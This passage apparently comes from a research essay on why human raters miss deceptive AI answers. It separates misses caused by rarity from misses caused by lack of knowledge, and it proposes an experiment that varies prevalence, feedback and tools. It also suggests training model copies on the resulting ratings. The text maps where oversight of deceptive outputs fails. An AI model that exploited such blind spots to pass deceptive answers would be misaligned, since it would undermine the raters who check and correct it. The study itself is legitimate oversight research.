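Raters would miss some deceptive outputs even if half of all outputs were deceptive, because they lack the knowledge to see what is wrong. We need evidence that similar raters would have caught the same output if deception had been common before we can attribute a miss to rarity.

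The experts in *EduPanel* missed most of the planted errors, even though the errors were not rare. They caught 51% of the false positives, where the AI reported something that was not there, and 40% of the false negatives, where it missed something that was. When shown a planted error and a correct rating, they would agree less with the error about 77% of the time. By the standard equations, experts with this ability would have to object to more than half of the correct ratings to catch 88% of the errors. Better information might solve this problem, but changing the experts' expectations would not.

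In a made-up example, raters cannot recognise 40 of 100 deceptive answers under any conditions. They catch 90% of the other 60 when deception is common and 60% when it is rare. Rarity therefore raises their misses from 46 to 64. Planted cases might eliminate the extra 18, but catching the other 46 would require more knowledge, better tools or more careful checking.

### An experiment that would settle the question

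Researchers could test the analogy directly by hiding the same deceptive answers among honest ones at prevalences of 50%, 10% and 1%. At each prevalence, some raters would receive feedback after every answer and others would not. Half of each group would be allowed to use search engines, run code and consult an AI critic. This design would give 12 conditions, with different raters in each.

The researchers should tell all raters the true prevalence at the start, because raters without feedback might not otherwise realise that deception is rare. The deceptive answers should also appear at similar points in every session, so that fatigue doesn't affect the comparison. The researchers should record misses, false alarms, how long raters spend, and which claims they check.

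| Result as deceptive answers become rarer | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Misses rise, false alarms fall and raters check just as much | Raters demand more evidence before flagging an answer |
| Misses rise and raters check fewer claims | Raters stop checking sooner |
| Misses stay the same and false alarms rise | Raters widen their definition of deception without catching more of it |
| Misses rise only when raters receive feedback | The effect may be weaker in jobs where raters seldom learn how they did |
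| Misses rise only when raters have no tools | Tools can offset the effect of rarity |
| Misses are equally high at all three prevalences | Raters cannot recognise most of the deception |

Afterwards, raters could re-judge the deceptive answers they had missed, mixed with an equal number of honest ones. If they missed an answer again, they probably could not recognise it as deceptive.

With 170 deceptive answers in each condition, the number calculated earlier, raters would have to check about 76,000 answers in total. At two minutes each, this would take about 2,500 hours and cost roughly $76,000 at $30 an hour, though raters with tools would need longer. Testing whether feedback or tools change the effect of rarity would take several times as many answers. That is a lot for a university laboratory but not for a large AI company.

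The experiment would not show whether deception adapts to raters, because the deceptive answers would be fixed in advance. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a small model on the same answers, one with the ratings from the 50% condition and the other with those from the 1% condition. If the copy trained on the 1% ratings then deceived people more often, the likely cause would be the raters' judgments, since the rest of the training would be identical.
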